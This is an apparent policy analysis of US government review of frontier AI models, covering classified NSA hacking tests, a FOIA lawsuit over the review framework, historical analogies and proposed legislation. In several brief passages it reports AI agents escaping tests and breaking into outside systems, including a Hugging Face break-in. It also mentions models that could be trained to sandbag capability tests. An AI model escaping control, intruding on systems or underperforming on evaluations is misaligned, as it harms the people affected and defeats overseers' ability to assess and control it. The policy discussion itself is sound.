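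The governments with the strongest legal powers over AI models don't necessarily know the most about the models' dangerous abilities. Britain can't block a release, yet UK AISI has published some of the best evidence on how well frontier models can attack computer networks. China can block a release, but it mostly tests for things other than dangerous abilities. A government designing its own review system could combine the EU's right of access with testing as early and as thorough as Britain's, but few countries have a market large enough to make American labs accept both.

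Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, wants one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker". He plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Burnham could more realistically aim for governments to accept each other's test results. Labs would then not have to repeat tests, and no one would have to give up control over releases.

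### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China each worry that the other will use AI against it, so neither is likely to let the other inspect an unreleased model. They can still tell each other about accidents. If an American lab's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the NSA. OpenAI itself took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign government would know much less.

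After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. For the channel to help during an incident, both sides need to know which incidents to report and who will answer at any hour. An American lab would also have to tell its own government about the incident first, and no general federal law clearly requires that.

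Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke describes both accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither commits a government to any specific action.

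Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included this. The omission matters because "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. The White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi did include a narrower point, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats can quote that account, although it isn't a treaty either.

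## Judging whether the review is sound

The NSA's tests for covered frontier models are classified, so people outside the agency can't tell how good they are, but they can still judge the procedure around them. A sound review has a trigger that developers know in advance, a time limit, competent testers, written reasons, equal treatment of companies, a way to appeal, and a check by someone outside the executive branch. As far as outsiders can tell, the American review doesn't fully meet any of these criteria.

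### Seven criteria

De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether officials will review the model. Under the June order, a developer can only ask officials. The answer helps that developer, but customers and rivals learn nothing from it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the threshold from one company's model to the next.

The order's 30-day limit is one of its better features, but it needs a clear start and a rule for what happens when time runs out. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left both undefined, along with the grounds for an extension. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 25 and the lab submits a repaired version a week later. If the clock restarts with each version, reviewing three versions could take three months. De Mooy wants the lab to be free to release its model when the limit expires, unless officials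 invoke a specific legal power. Under her rule, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by being slow, so officials should probably be able to extend a review once, in writing.

CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are careful, which is some evidence that its testers are competent. But the centre has lost staff, and outsiders have seen no results from the NSA's classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA's Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent is in a position to catch a mistake.

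Officials who have to explain in writing why a model can't be released yet will find it harder to act on a hunch or a grudge. De Mooy proposes that they give written reasons for each decision and choose from a short list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. In June, by Anthropic's account, officials described the Fable 5 jailbreak to the company only verbally. Secrecy is a weak excuse for not putting it in writing, since a lab with cleared staff could read a classified explanation.

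Outsiders would need to compare similar cases to judge whether officials treat companies equally, but they have very little information to work with. They do know which labs commented on the draft framework before the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. With so few labs, readers could often guess which company a figure described, but that hardly matters once the model is on sale.

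A right of appeal matters less when a developer can refuse to comply. A lab can ignore UK AISI's findings and release its model. In the United States, the export order on Fable 5 made refusal look risky, and the law behind that order gives companies little protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can appeal an ordinary licensing decision to the under secretary, who is not a neutral judge because they run the export bureau that made it.

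Courts have provided the strongest outside check so far. In her August ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon, Judge Lin wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Her first order in that case came 17 days after Anthropic sued. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so at that speed a court could barely have acted in time even if someone had sued on the first day, and Legion LegalTech sued on the eleventh. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling for the Pentagon also shows that a company can't count on judges to question a security claim.

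### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has sued to obtain the review's rules. On 7 August it asked four offices for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the programme. It also asked about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It filed suit on 1 September against ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau.

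Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the June order calls for classified tests but not for a classified framework. It quotes a White House official who accepted in August that the material was unclassified but saw no reason to "broadcast" it. It asks the judge to make the offices finish searching by 15 September and produce what they can by the end of that month.

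The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to release the key documents. On 30 October ONCD replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index.

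| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and executive branch privileges |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Executive branch privileges |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming their trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

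By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

The government has a stronger case for withholding the partners' names than the framework. The names came from customer lists that labs had given ONCD in confidence, and the exemption for business information is meant to protect that kind of record. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, so officials must either have classified the framework since August or be stretching the exemption. The 2015 law protects what companies tell the government about threats and defences, and it isn't obvious why it would cover rules that officials wrote. Privilege for presidential communications may be the government's best argument. But in 2013 a judge in the same court ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive that officials had circulated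 widely, and officials have already shown the framework to companies.

Outsiders have still learned a little from the index. The government cites a draft of the executive order as its record on legal authority, which suggests that the search found no separate legal opinion. The messages to labs began the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and continued into mid-September, so officials were involved in partner access for at least 12 weeks.

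The framework could become public even if Protect Democracy loses. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't apply to Congress, and Democrats won both chambers in November. From January their committees can subpoena the seven pages, though the White House could claim executive privilege.

### Should the threshold be secret?

Secrecy makes the threshold harder for labs to game. It also hinders attackers, who could otherwise learn from the tests which abilities worry officials, and perhaps which systems they haven't fixed yet. According to a commentary in Semafor, the review's real use is to give the government a head start with new hacking tools, for attack as well as defence. No government would want to publish what it learns that way.

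If the threshold is secret, a company can't plan a launch or tell customers when a product will be ready. Outsiders also can't notice if officials set the threshold so high that no model meets it, or lower it for a company they dislike.

Officials could meet most of both sides' concerns by publishing the level of ability that triggers a review and keeping the test details secret, as exam boards do. De Mooy suggests stating in unclassified form which kinds of ability trigger a review. For example, officials could say that they will review any model able to take over a small, undefended company network without help. UK AISI has published results on that kind of test since April, so attackers would learn very little. A lab wouldn't know which network the testers would use, but it could still train its model to do badly on such tests in general, which is a reason to look for sandbagging.

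### Is a voluntary review really a licence?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government in effect already licenses frontier models. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but says that together the steps let officials determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Every lab could see from the export order what might happen if it displeased officials, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at their request.

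Conner works for a think tank on the left, but people on the right make the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cites the same two cases.

The administration responds that it is only requesting cooperation. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that regulation would have to come from Congress. Labs also have their own reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testers and some protection from blame if something goes wrong. Still, a company may find even a sincere government request awkward to refuse.

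The messages in the Protect Democracy case somewhat support Conner's view. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index describes them as identifying partners "cleared" for early access, which sounds like more than receiving a list. But one of the messages is a letter from the Commerce Department, and it may concern Mythos 5, which legally needed a licence for most of June. Conner seems right about June. Whether he is right about the months since depends on what would happen to a lab that refused a review, and no lab is publicly known to have refused one. If a lab released a covered model without a review and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's position.

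A formal licence might suit the labs better than the present arrangement, because licensing laws usually include published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. The order may have made such a law easier to write. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observes that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates the benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

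### Is hacking enough?

A hacking test usually has a clear answer, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't. Software can score it, and testers can run ten attempts in a few days. Measuring how much a model helps people make a pathogen takes much longer. Measurements for loss of control barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one proposed federal framework and found that the framework's main requirements relied on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that nobody has yet developed. Officials with 30 days have good reason to start with what they can measure.

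A review limited to hacking can miss the most likely disasters. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he expects AI-enabled terrorism on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic to come from an open-weight model or from a closed model with poor safeguards. The White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and the order's threshold measures a model's capabilities, not how well its safeguards hold. If Casper is right, the review excludes one of the two likely sources and could easily miss the other.

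The gap is smaller for loss of control than for biology. A model that escapes its developer's control usually has to break into something, as OpenAI's models did in July, so a hacking test will identify many of the models most able to escape. The test doesn't measure whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, so biology should be the first addition. CAISI already tests for it under its own agreements, and officials could build on that work.

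### Encryption export controls

De Mooy cites encryption as evidence that the government can publish a threshold and keep its assessment methods secret. In the early 1990s the United States controlled encryption software as a munition. From 1992 companies could export many products fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try:

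- 40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys
- 56 bits: 2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys, or 65,536 times as many

Any programmer could read the rule and build a product that complied. Publishing it also gave foreign governments a fair idea of what the NSA could break. The government of the time tolerated that disclosure, although a similar concern is now used to argue for secrecy.

The threshold became outdated, though. In 1997 a graduate student with a network of university computers broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in under three days. American companies had been selling foreigners products that amateurs could crack. In 2000 the government dropped the length limit for most commercial products but kept a review. Today, for many products, a company sends technical details to the Commerce Department and the NSA and can export after 30 days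 unless officials object or pause the count to ask for more information. De Mooy wants a default much like this for AI models.

In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges also found fault with the older system. It held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional, partly because they gave officials too much discretion and left applicants no meaningful way to appeal to a judge. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The ruling is no longer binding, but its objections would apply to a secret AI review that labs couldn't refuse.

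An AI capability threshold is harder to check than a limit on encryption key length. A programmer chooses the length of a key and anyone can check it, while a lab can find out how well a model hacks only by testing it. Cutting a product's keys to 40 bits to satisfy the rule really did make its encryption weak, but a model trained to score just below a published threshold might still be dangerous. An AI threshold therefore needs secret test questions, which key-length limits never needed.

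### Resident bank examiners

Federal examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades. They read internal reports, question managers, check whether controls work, and grade the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The agencies publish their rules but keep each bank's grade secret, even from its shareholders. A bank can appeal a finding within the agency that made it. A lead examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before taking a job at the bank they examined.

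*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan from November, would place independent examiners inside AI labs, like those at banks and nuclear power plants. The big advantage over a 30-day review is that an examiner who is there all year can see how a lab tests and uses a model long before release, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. METR's staff already do some of this at Anthropic, but by invitation.

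Problems can go unfixed even when examiners work on site. JPMorgan had dozens of examiners on its premises in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had kept information from its regulator, and that the regulator had failed to follow up on breaches of risk limits it knew about. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. AI examiners would need the power to set a deadline and stop a model if the lab missed it.

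AI examiners would also have a harder job than bank examiners, who can compare a bank's capital with its likely losses and study thousands of past failures. Frontier models have no equivalent of capital, and their record of failures is short. Regulators can close a failing bank over a weekend and pay its depositors, but an AI regulator couldn't recover stolen weights. Banking regulators also aren't usually major customers of the banks they supervise, whereas an AI examiner who reported to the NSA would work for one of the lab's users. Examiners would therefore need to work for some other agency.

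### Proposed replacements

The main House proposal began in June as a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* compares with the draft. The later bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft. It also creates a public register of large frontier developers and requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the firms that audit AI labs are still independent of those labs.

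Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) don't require anyone to be hurt, so the act is more likely than California's law to cover something like OpenAI's July break-in. But it excludes lawful federal activity from the risks that developers must consider, so the NSA's own hacking with a model would not count.

The other proposals range from a small repair of the June order to a ban.

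| Proposal | Trigger | Examiner | Penalty or duty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 training operations | Independent auditors | Disclosure, audits and security testing | Its sponsors have moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report of a serious incident | None before release | The Commerce Department must notify congressional leaders and committees | Fairly good |
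| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | A model's level on a hazard scale | Independent examiners inside labs | "Real consequences" for hiding known risks | Unclear |
| Federation of American Scientists | The NSA's classified threshold | Federally funded research centres | None, since the review stays voluntary | Possible without Congress, if the administration is willing |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence, or traits that could lead to it | Presumably a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Outlaws such systems and pauses advanced development | Poor while Trump can veto it |

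The November framework goes furthest towards fixing the problem of scope. Its hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. Standards officials, national laboratories and security and health agencies would have six months to write the scale, which looks optimistic because nobody has good measures for loss of control. The document opens without naming an author or sponsor, so it is hard to guess how many votes it could attract.

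In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu asks for much less. Liu wants research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess models before federal agencies make the final decision. These centres already do secret work for the government and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The weakness is that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of the centres. The assessors would therefore be independent of the labs but not of the labs' most powerful government customer.

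Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their superintelligence ban in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that Casar now favours a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), a newer proposal, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Testing before use matters because it could cover models that a lab runs only internally.

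Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which has the strongest protection against arbitrary restrictions. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, on the same scale as in California's law. The June order on Fable 5 would probably have failed that test, at least on the public evidence. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that would have protected it, but so would any other lab that fell out with an administration.

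Any bill has to get past the Senate and the President. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but doubts that a strong one could survive a veto. He sees more hope for narrower measures, including better protection of model weights and perhaps mandatory incident reports to Congress, and for attaching provisions to must-pass bills.

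Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI in the House, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. State experience also suggests that modest bills are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

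### The case for no statute

Some critics of the present system don't want Congress to make it mandatory. Kristian Stout, quoted in International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), praised the June order for keeping the review voluntary but worried that classified benchmarks could turn it into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. A compulsory licence would make that more likely, because large labs can afford lawyers and compliance staff and start-ups often can't.

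Congress could also easily take two years to amend a law, while hacking tests can go out of date within months. Detailed requirements might be obsolete before they took effect, or force labs to hire certified assessors who don't exist yet. A critic of one bill, quoted in Roll Call, warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets. Meanwhile, labs have let CAISI, METR and others examine their models without any federal law requiring it.

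Labs can take back what they give voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to stay free to go further.

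Even without a statute on AI review, the government has power over models. The Commerce Department took two models offline under a law that Congress passed in 2018 with other technologies in mind, and a future administration could do it again. The case against legislation is good for technical standards, which nobody yet knows how to write well, but much weaker for procedure. Congress could set a deadline for reviews, require written reasons and send disputes to a judge without first settling how to measure loss of control.
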